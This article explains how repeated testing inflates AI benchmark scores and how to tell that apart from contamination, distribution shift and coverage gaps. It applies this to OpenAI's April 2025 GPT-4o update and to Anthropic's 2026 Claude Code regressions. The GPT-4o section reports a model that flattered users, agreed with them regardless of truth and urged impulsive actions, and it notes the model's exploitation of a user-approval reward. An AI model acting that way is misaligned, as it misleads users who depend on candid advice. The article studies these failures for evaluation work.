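# Benchmark overfitting and held-out evaluation when many teams change one deployed AI system

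## How repeated testing inflates a score

Benchmark overfitting happens when developers consult the same tests and act on the results so often that an AI system's scores rise faster than its real quality. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The usual defence is held-out evaluation, in which developers keep some test questions out of training and tuning so that the score on them estimates performance on new questions. In a 1973 textbook quoted in Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), Richard Duda and Peter Hart described a classifier that goes through a long series of refinements, each tested on the same data. They called this "training on the testing data" and observed that it often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new samples.

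In a company that runs an AI product, the problem arises when many teams change one deployed system at once and use the same set of tests to decide which changes ship. The system includes a language model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), tools such as a search engine or a code runner, and often a retrieval component that fetches documents for the model to read. One team rewrites the system prompt, another replaces the search tool, and a third trains a new version of the model.

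Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* describes such an arrangement for coding agents (CI, continuous integration, means automatic checks on every change to shared code). The test suite runs on a schedule and whenever someone edits the files that steer the agent. A change that lowers the pass rate goes to review before it merges, and the team adds a test after every production incident. Without such tests, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams catch problems only in production, "where fixing one failure creates others". The tests are worth having, but it is less clear what their scores mean after they have been used to check a few hundred changes.

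### Which data do which job

Machine learning textbooks distinguish three sets of data. A system learns its parameters from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and the test set to score the finished system. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, validation data are for evaluating and tuning a trained system, while testing data are for an "independent evaluation".

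A test set loses its independence through repeated use. Textbooks advise keeping it in a "vault" until the end of the work, but Hardt and Recht point out that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. A company's shared suite has the same problem. Everyone may call it a test set, but it serves as a validation set once its scores decide which variant ships. The company then has no independent score unless someone has set aside other questions.

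All of this is offline evaluation, which means testing a system on stored tasks before users see it. The alternative is an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users of the current one. An A/B test measures something closer to what the company cares about, but it needs real users and usually takes days or weeks. Offline tests are easy enough to run on dozens of variants, so teams tend to use them for most of the selection.

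### What luck adds to the best score

A score from a finite test is partly luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of this luck. Prediction noise arises because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Data noise arises because the test contains only one sample of questions, and another equally good sample would have suited the system a little better or worse. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the lead means little, since chance typically moves such a count by about five. Comparing two versions question by question on the same test removes much of the data noise, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. Averaging several runs reduces the prediction noise, though some noise always remains.

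Suppose that k variants all have the same true quality, and that each measured score equals this quality plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each score on its own is a fair estimate of the true quality, but the highest of the k scores tends to be too high because it is the one with the largest error.

How large is that error? A single normal error exceeds t standard deviations with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2), so among k errors about k·e^(−t²/2) do so. Setting this count to one gives t = √(2 ln k), the level that about one error in k reaches. The best of k equal variants should therefore gain about

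σ√(2 ln k)

from noise alone. This is selection inflation, also known as the winner's curse: the part of a winner's score that is luck, present because someone picked the best of several noisy results.

The formula overestimates the inflation, especially for small k, because it is an upper bound on the expected gain that the true value approaches slowly as k grows. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the exact figure for four candidates as 1.03σ, where the formula yields 1.67σ. For 50 candidates, the exact figure is 2.25σ and the formula yields 2.80σ. The formula still shows that inflation grows very slowly with the number of variants. Going from 5 to 50 variants does not quite double it. Inflation also shrinks slowly as the test grows, because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the inflation takes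 four times as many questions.

### Ten teams and fifty worthless variants

Suppose a shared test has 1,000 questions and a variant is neither better nor worse than the current release. On each question, the variant has a 5% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one and a 5% chance of doing the reverse. Each question then contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, with a variance of 0.10. The average over 1,000 questions has a variance of 0.0001, so its standard deviation is 0.01, or 1 percentage point. The example is not extreme, since the variance per question ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2 when Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions.

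The best of 50 such variants will seem to gain about 2.2 points. Requiring a lead of two standard deviations before shipping doesn't help much, because there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 50 will reach it.

If ten teams split the same 50 variants evenly, each team tries five, picks the best and reports its gain. The best of five gains 1.16 standard deviations on average, so each team reports a modest, believable gain of about 1.2 points. The ten reported gains add up to about 12 points, but the ten changes together yield no gain on fresh questions.

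A team can inflate its reported gains even if it tests only one variant. If the variant has no real effect and the team reports the result only when the score goes up, the average reported gain is 0.8 points. A variant that lowers the true score by 1 point still shows a gain about one time in six, and in those cases the measurement overstates the variant's effect by 1.5 points on average.

These numbers assume that the measured differences are independent, but they are not quite independent, because all fifty variants are compared with the same current release on the same 1,000 questions. If the release was unlucky on those questions, every variant looks better by comparison. Hu and Tang split the error into a shared part and a part specific to each variant, and in their runs the specific part made up roughly 44 to 60% of the variance. With those proportions, the best of fifty gains 1.5 to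 1.7 points rather than 2.2, and the ten reports add up to 8 or 9 points rather than 12. The shared part averages to zero over many possible tests, but a company has only one test, and a shared error of typical size would move the total of the ten reports by another six or seven points, up or down.

The example also has all ten teams measuring against one release at the same time. If the changes ship one after another, the current release is an earlier winner whose score already includes some luck, so it is harder to beat on the same questions. Hu and Tang found that later gains on a reused test were overstated less than their formula for fresh questions implies, though the luck already in the score remained. Inflation can also be far larger than the logarithm implies in the worst case of adaptive reuse, where earlier scores shape each new attempt. Allouah and Duchi (2026) stress in *How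 Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this holds even for a hidden test set.

Real variants are rarely all worthless, and selection does find the better ones. How much of a winner's lead is real depends on what *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. Suppose the true quality of the fifty variants also varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best one then leads the average by about 3.2 points, and half of that is real. Shipping that variant is the right decision, but reporting a 3.2-point lead overstates how much better it is.

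Measured effects vary widely, mostly with the size of the test. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final score of a self-improving loop exceeded its accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop chose among candidates using 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. With 16 validation questions, GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, reported a gain of 18.8 points on classifying bank customers' requests, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

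On large public benchmarks the effect is smaller, but so are the differences that people care about. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the tasks, ranking the models on each subset, and checking how far the winner's score fell on the full set. The top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, depending on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, it was too high by 0.9 points, slightly more than the 0.8 points by which the median new record in 2025 beat the old one. Keeping a benchmark private does not remove this bias, because sampling noise causes it even when nobody has seen the questions.

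### Four causes of a gap, and how to tell them apart

Selection inflation is only one reason a score can differ from real quality. Another is contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions or answers. A third is distribution shift, where later questions differ in kind or difficulty from the test questions. A fourth is a coverage gap, where no test in use measures a quality that matters to users. Each calls for a different repair, so it matters which one is at work, but a single disappointing score is not enough to identify it.

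*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) splits the drop in an image classifier's score from an old test set to a new one into three terms. The adaptivity gap is the amount that tuning to the old questions has added to the score. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the two sources of questions. The third term is the sampling error of the new set, which anyone can compute from its size. Separating the first two terms requires comparing many models, because models differ in how much they were tuned on the old test. If tuning caused the drop, the later, more heavily tuned models should lose the most. If the new questions are harder, every model should lose, including those never tuned on the test.

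The same reasoning works for a deployed system, though it is better to compare gains than raw scores. Suppose a release gained 5 points over its predecessor on the shared suite, and teams then score both versions on fresh questions. If the new questions are harder, both scores fall, so the change in difficulty largely cancels out. If the gain shrinks to 1 point, selection inflation is a likely explanation, and the records of the search can support or weaken it. If so, the gain should shrink more where teams tried more variants and less where the test had more questions. Rejected variants should keep their scores or even improve a little, because bad luck contributed to their rejection.

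Contamination depends on what a model was trained on, not on how many changes teams tested against the benchmark. If two models score equally on old questions but only one could have seen them in training, that model's score drops more on new questions of equal difficulty. Contamination can therefore change how models rank, whereas a shift in difficulty usually doesn't. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that rankings used to replicate well from one dataset to another even where absolute scores did not, but that with models trained on the internet, a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test". The cleanest evidence comes from *LeakScale* (2026), which trains matched copies of a model with and without exposure to newly made test material and takes the difference in score as the effect of exposure.

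Companies seldom have such matched copies, and the statistical detectors used instead are weak. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models, and the detectors were right in 201 of 335 checks. One of the three compares a model's familiarity with the suspect questions and with questions it has certainly not seen. If the two sets differ in style, the method can mistake that difference (distribution shift) for evidence that the model was trained on the suspect questions (contamination). Records of what went into the training data are better evidence than any of these detectors.

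A coverage gap differs from the problems above because fresh questions of the same kind confirm the 5-point gain. The sign of a coverage gap is that the gain replicates but the downstream impact, meaning what the change does for users or their work, is zero or negative. Researchers discuss the wider problem as one of construct validity, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as the degree to which a benchmark captures the ability it is supposed to measure.

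### What each safeguard can reach

Three common safeguards are a held-out set, rotation (replacing used test questions with new ones), and measuring downstream impact directly.

| Cause | Held-out set | Rotation | Downstream measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection inflation | Yes, as long as its scores do not choose the winner | Yes, since old luck does not carry over to new questions | Yes, with the same condition as for a held-out set |
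| Contamination | Only if the questions stay private | Yes for copied questions, not for familiar patterns | Yes |
| Distribution shift | No, if it comes from the same pool as the old test | Only if the new questions come from current use | Yes, for the users measured |
| Coverage gap | No | Only if someone adds a new kind of test | Only for outcomes that someone records |

The condition in the first row is easy to break. If each of the ten teams scores its winner once on a fresh held-out set of 1,000 questions, the ten results will scatter around zero. But if the company then ships only the changes with positive results, it will ship about five, with an average apparent gain of 0.8 points each. The total false gain is now 4 points instead of 12, but it is still not zero because the company used the held-out set to select changes.

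The size of the held-out set also matters. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current versions of each loop on 64 questions that had not been used for selection. On average, the reported gains were then no longer too high, and they were typically off by 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 before. But the real gains in these runs were often no bigger than 5.7 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that it would take a few hundred questions to detect gains of a few points.

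Keeping test questions private prevents only one form of contamination, in which the questions themselves reach the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) also counts other forms, and sorts them all by the safeguard each one defeats. The model may have read the documents from which someone wrote the questions, or learned the outcome that a forecasting question asks about. It may have seen so many problems of the same pattern that a new one needs little reasoning. It may also find the answer during the test, for instance in the version history of the code it has to repair. Rotating the questions deals with some of these cases, but the model still benefits from familiarity when a new question follows an old template, and no choice of questions stops an agent from looking up the answer.

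Rotating the test questions makes it hard to compare scores from before and after the change, because a slightly easier set will look like progress. Teams can mostly fix this by also scoring the old release on the new questions.

Downstream measurement can detect the widest range of problems because it doesn't rely on the stored questions, but it shows only that users gained less than the scores predicted, not why. A/B tests that decide what ships also have their own winner's curse, for which statisticians have developed corrections. They also measure only the outcomes someone chose to record, so an experiment that counts clicks and ratings for two weeks will miss harmful behavior that users rate highly, or harm that takes months to appear.

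## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them whether or not they were right, validated their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement announcing the update's withdrawal. OpenAI's much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and explained how the company builds and checks its updates.

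### Many changes, one model

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. To make an update, staff often tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it for launch. The adjustments in April included better use of user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's ability to use stored information about a user) and fresher data.

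These adjustments affect post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. Separate signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

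*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a step that OpenAI's account leaves out. Engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. The favourite was a version staff called HH.

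### What the checks reported

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. The scores generally looked good, including those on behavior. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

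Expert testers also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behavior felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the newspaper is right, OpenAI released the update despite having largely detected the problem.

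The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI reports no problem found by these evaluations, and there was little reason to expect one, since an assistant can pass such tests while telling ordinary users that their bad ideas are brilliant.

The last check was an A/B test with a small number of users. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

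OpenAI then launched the update because of its good test results, despite a few testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considered the biggest mistake of the episode to be letting automated tests and A/B results override the testers' concerns. The choice was harder at the time than it looks now. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) notes that models often feel odd and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. A company that held back every such model would probably hold back some good ones, and OpenAI did not report how often its testers' doubts had proved groundless.

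The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April, and users soon complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

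The rollback only partly solved the problem. It restored a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback is a weak remedy for a gap in test coverage, because the older version may well have passed the same incomplete tests.

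### How good changes could make a bad model

Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

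Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4 points. The flattering answer still scores 0.6 points lower with one change and 0.2 points lower with two, so training continues to discourage flattery. With all three, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training begins to encourage flattery. The effects on the reward add up, but the model's behavior reverses when the total changes sign. Tests of each change alone, or even of every pair, would not reveal the reversal.

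Ten optional changes allow 1,024 combinations, far too many to train and test, but a company only has to evaluate the one it plans to ship. OpenAI did evaluate that combination. The interaction between changes may explain how the model became sycophantic, but OpenAI could still have caught the problem if it had measured sycophancy in the finished model.

There is also little evidence for an interaction. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from models trained with one of the changes left out, which would test it directly. If the separate tests did not measure sycophancy either, each change could have made the model a little more flattering without anyone noticing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

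Lambert also puts much of the blame on the feedback signal. He infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. He thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it extended its tests. If this one reward caused the problem, OpenAI could lower its weight, but if several changes caused it together, every new combination of changes needs its own check for sycophancy.

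### Coverage gap or lucky winner?

Of the four causes of a gap between scores and quality, only a coverage gap is documented for this update. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no launch test for sycophancy and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

Selection inflation is possible, because OpenAI picked HH as the best of several candidates, first on offline scores and then on users' reactions. Luck probably had only a small effect in the second step, though. If five equally good candidates each went to 100,000 users, half of whom came back on a given day, chance would typically move each return rate by about 0.16 percentage points, and the best of the five would look about 0.18 points better than it was. OpenAI did not publish the size of its test or compare HH's results before and after launch, so outsiders can't check how large the inflation was.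 The public complaints don't show this either, since people who complain loudly may not be typical users.

Choosing the best-liked candidate can also favour flattery even when chance plays no part in the scores. If some candidates flatter more than others and users reward it, the winner will tend to be one that flatters more. Its lead in approval would then hold up with new users.

Contamination does not explain the case well, because leaked questions could have raised the offline scores but could not have made live users prefer the model. Distribution shift may have contributed. OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Tests designed around older uses would give little weight to the conversations in which flattery can do the most harm.

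The A/B test gave a misleading result even though it measured real users. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the test counted the same kind of clicks. A rise in approval therefore showed that the training had worked, but it was weak evidence that the answers had improved. Testing on new users does not remove a bias that the reward and the test share.

The test also measured approval over too short a time. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may enjoy praise on the first day and distrust it after a month, and measuring that change requires something like a long-running holdout group.

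However, users do not always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about things such as investments and gifts, some after chatting with an ordinary AI model and some with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The economists suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. If so, approval may rise with flattery up to a point and then fall, and a company cannot fix the metric by subtracting a constant.

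### Did the repairs work?

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability, personality and the like as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, add sycophancy tests to the launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. Outsiders can see some of the new tests and their scores, but they have much more difficulty finding out whether a tester's objection has since stopped a release.

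The first published scores came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a test of sycophancy in conversations that resemble real use, where lower scores are better. GPT-4o scores 0.145, the new default model, gpt-5-main, scores 0.052, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scores 0.040. In early A/B tests, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The improvement of about 64% on the test's stored prompts therefore carried over to real traffic. The comparison is with the latest GPT-4o, so the figures do not measure how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

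OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so these numbers again measure something close to what it trained for. The score is a better target than thumbs-up clicks, because it is meant to penalise flattery even when the user enjoys it. But any form of flattery that the scoring overlooks would be missed in both training and testing. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that such training may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, but still counts the move away from blatant flattery as a large short-term improvement.

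Some users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By March 2026, users were complaining that ChatGPT sounded stiff and overbearing, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026). In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI described that month's update as a direct response to user feedback and conceded that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks". A test for flattery evidently does not catch the opposite fault, and user approval still influences what OpenAI changes.

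OpenAI has since built more of its evaluations from real conversations. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the most ambitious of these evaluations. Staff take recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, and delete the old model's last answer. The candidate model writes a new answer, and another model checks it for unwanted behavior. After release, staff run the same check on live conversations to see how accurate the forecast was. They don't have to guess which prompts will cause trouble, and the result doesn't depend on whether the user liked the answer.

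Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts did no better on the study's main statistical score than assuming no change from the previous model.

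The study tracked 20 behaviors. Sycophancy was not among them, but one of the closest was emotional reliance, where the model encourages a harmful dependence on itself. The previous model did this in 12.6 of every 100,000 answers. Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 10.6 for GPT-5.4 but observed 32.1. The simulation replaces only one answer, and dependence might build up over many. However, early trials with longer simulations brought no meaningful improvement. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product.

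Users noticed the flattery within two days of the April update, so it was probably common enough to appear in a modest sample of conversations. A replay might have caught it if someone had checked the answers for flattery. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find unforeseen problems after release by examining how users respond. That should work better for errors that annoy people than for flattery they enjoy.

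OpenAI now also simulates whole conversations to test for emotional reliance. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users hold long exchanges with the model and every answer counts toward the score, not only the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The conversations are difficult by design, so the scores do not estimate how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

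Independent measurements give less reason to think that sycophancy has declined across the industry. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a user facing a decision revealed which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend since 2024. This does not contradict OpenAI's figures, because those cover one company's models and a broader range of conversations, while the experiment mainly measured how one-sided the arguments were.

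A sycophancy score also doesn't measure downstream impact. In the same experiment, chatting with the ordinary model, which was itself sycophantic, brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. The more sycophantic version had almost no such effect. The ordinary model apparently gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias. But these were short chats about single decisions, so they provide little evidence about people who confide in ChatGPT for hours a day, as some did in the nearly 50 mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries's newspaper uncovered.

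## The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which lets Claude models read and edit a user's files and run commands. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic traced these complaints to three separate changes in the harness, the software around its models that assembles the system prompt, stores the conversation and chooses the model's settings. Developers who sent requests directly to the models through Anthropic's API saw no effect. OpenAI's sycophantic update, by contrast, had combined many adjustments in one new model.

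| Change | In effect | Models affected | Results before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No fault found |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No loss found |

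### A trade-off that users rejected

The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it acts. More reasoning generally gives better output, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it made high effort the default in Claude Code. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen.

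On most tasks in Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. It also avoided the occasional very long waits. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company added a notice at startup and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic changed the default back to high.

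This problem needed little diagnosis, because Anthropic had announced the change and users told it they wanted the old default back. Internal tests had measured the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal tests failed to catch any of the three problems, which isn't quite right for this one. Fresh test questions would probably have shown the same small loss of quality and large gain in speed, so a held-out set would not have changed the decision.

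It is also unclear how many users minded. Those who stayed on medium may have been satisfied or may never have looked at the setting, and Anthropic published no figures that would distinguish the two.

### A bug in sessions left idle

A language model does not retain a conversation between requests, so Claude Code resends the history, including the model's earlier reasoning, at every turn. Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of recent history to avoid repeating that work. If the user is away long enough, the servers discard the copy and must process the whole history again when the user returns. Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, gave the extreme example, quoted by InfoQ, of a user with 900,000 tokens (word fragments) of history who returns after an hour and uses up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

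On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce this cost. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it instead deleted all but the most recent block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

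Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Some also complained that their usage allowance ran out too fast. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each deletion changed the history and made the cached copy unusable.

The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only after an hour's pause, which an ordinary automated test is unlikely to include. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

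Anthropic called this a corner case, but how rare it was depended on the user. According to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*, Willison had 11 sessions open when the report came out and often works in old ones. For someone with those habits, the bug could affect much of a day's work.

Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug and didn't measure how often the reviewer would wrongly flag sound code.

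### A length limit that passed its tests

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic took several steps to curb this, including adding a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the line internally for several weeks, found no loss on the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

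Because of that timing, users of Opus 4.7 had never tried it in Claude Code without the limit, so they could not tell whether the model or the prompt had caused the damage.

Anthropic found the effect by ablation: engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the length limit on 20 April.

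Ablation compares two prompts that differ only in one line, using the same model, tools and tasks, so it separates that line's effect from everything else that changed on the same day. It also measures the line's effect alongside the other lines, which mattered here because Anthropic says the limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. But ablation can miss some effects. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, deleting either one may change nothing, so each will look harmless.

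The strength of the evidence for the 3% drop is hard to judge because Anthropic did not publish the number of evaluations or their sizes. Suppose there were 20, each with 300 questions, and that a harmless line turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, like the worthless variants in the ten-team example. Chance would then typically move each score by 1.8 points, and at least one of the 20 evaluations would show a drop of 3 points or more about 64% of the time, which is selection inflation in reverse. Chance is a much weaker explanation because the drop appeared in two models. If their errors were independent, a harmless line would produce such a drop in both models on the same evaluation only about 5% of the time, though the errors are probably not fully independent because both models answered the same questions. Still, removing one line has little downside,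 so Anthropic didn't need very strong evidence to do it.

InfoQ reports another, much weaker piece of evidence. After the withdrawal, a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief, and wrote a script to counteract five unwanted behaviors in the model. InfoQ takes the reported improvement as confirmation that the length limit had done harm. But the script changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them mattered.

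### Was the first set of evaluations overfitted?

Anthropic's report does not establish that overfitting occurred. The length limit passed one set of evaluations and did worse on part of a broader set, which is consistent with overfitting but has at least two other possible explanations. The first set may have had a coverage gap, with no tasks that the limit harms. It may also have been too small. With 300 questions and the same noise as above, a team that reacts only to drops of at least two standard deviations would miss a real loss of 3 points about 64% of the time.

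Overfitting would require engineers to have tried many wordings on the same evaluations and kept one that scored well by chance. This could have happened, since Anthropic began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release, but the company does not say how many versions it tried or what they scored. Testing the limit on many new tasks of the same kinds would help distinguish overfitting from a coverage gap, because a coverage gap would hide the loss on those tasks too.

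### Why the complaints looked like noise

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

A fault that affects few sessions barely moves an average. Suppose users rate 10,000 sessions a day and normally mark 2% of them as bad. If a fault triples that rate in 5% of sessions, the overall rate rises to only 2.2%. Chance alone typically moves the daily rate by 0.14 points, and weekends or new releases may move it further, so few people would notice. Among the 500 affected sessions, the rate rises from 2% to 6%, which is more than six times the typical chance variation for a group that size. But engineers can make that comparison only if they already suspect which sessions are affected, such as idle ones.

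Because of the timing, it would also have been hard to match complaints to any one change from their total number alone. The lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. After Anthropic restored high effort, people who returned to idle sessions still got forgetful answers for another three days. None of the three problems was present for the next six days, until the length limit took effect.

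Logs of what the agent did are less ambiguous than complaints. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, but the company's report does not confirm every claim in the audit, and a change over time is not enough to identify the cause.

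### Staff were testing a different program

Many Anthropic employees used a build of Claude Code that contained new features under test instead of the public build, so their experience was weaker evidence of what customers would see. An experiment that ran only on the company's internal servers also made the caching bug harder to reproduce.

When many people change one product at once, one change can hide a bug introduced by another. Here, engineers missed the bug even when they tested public builds, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

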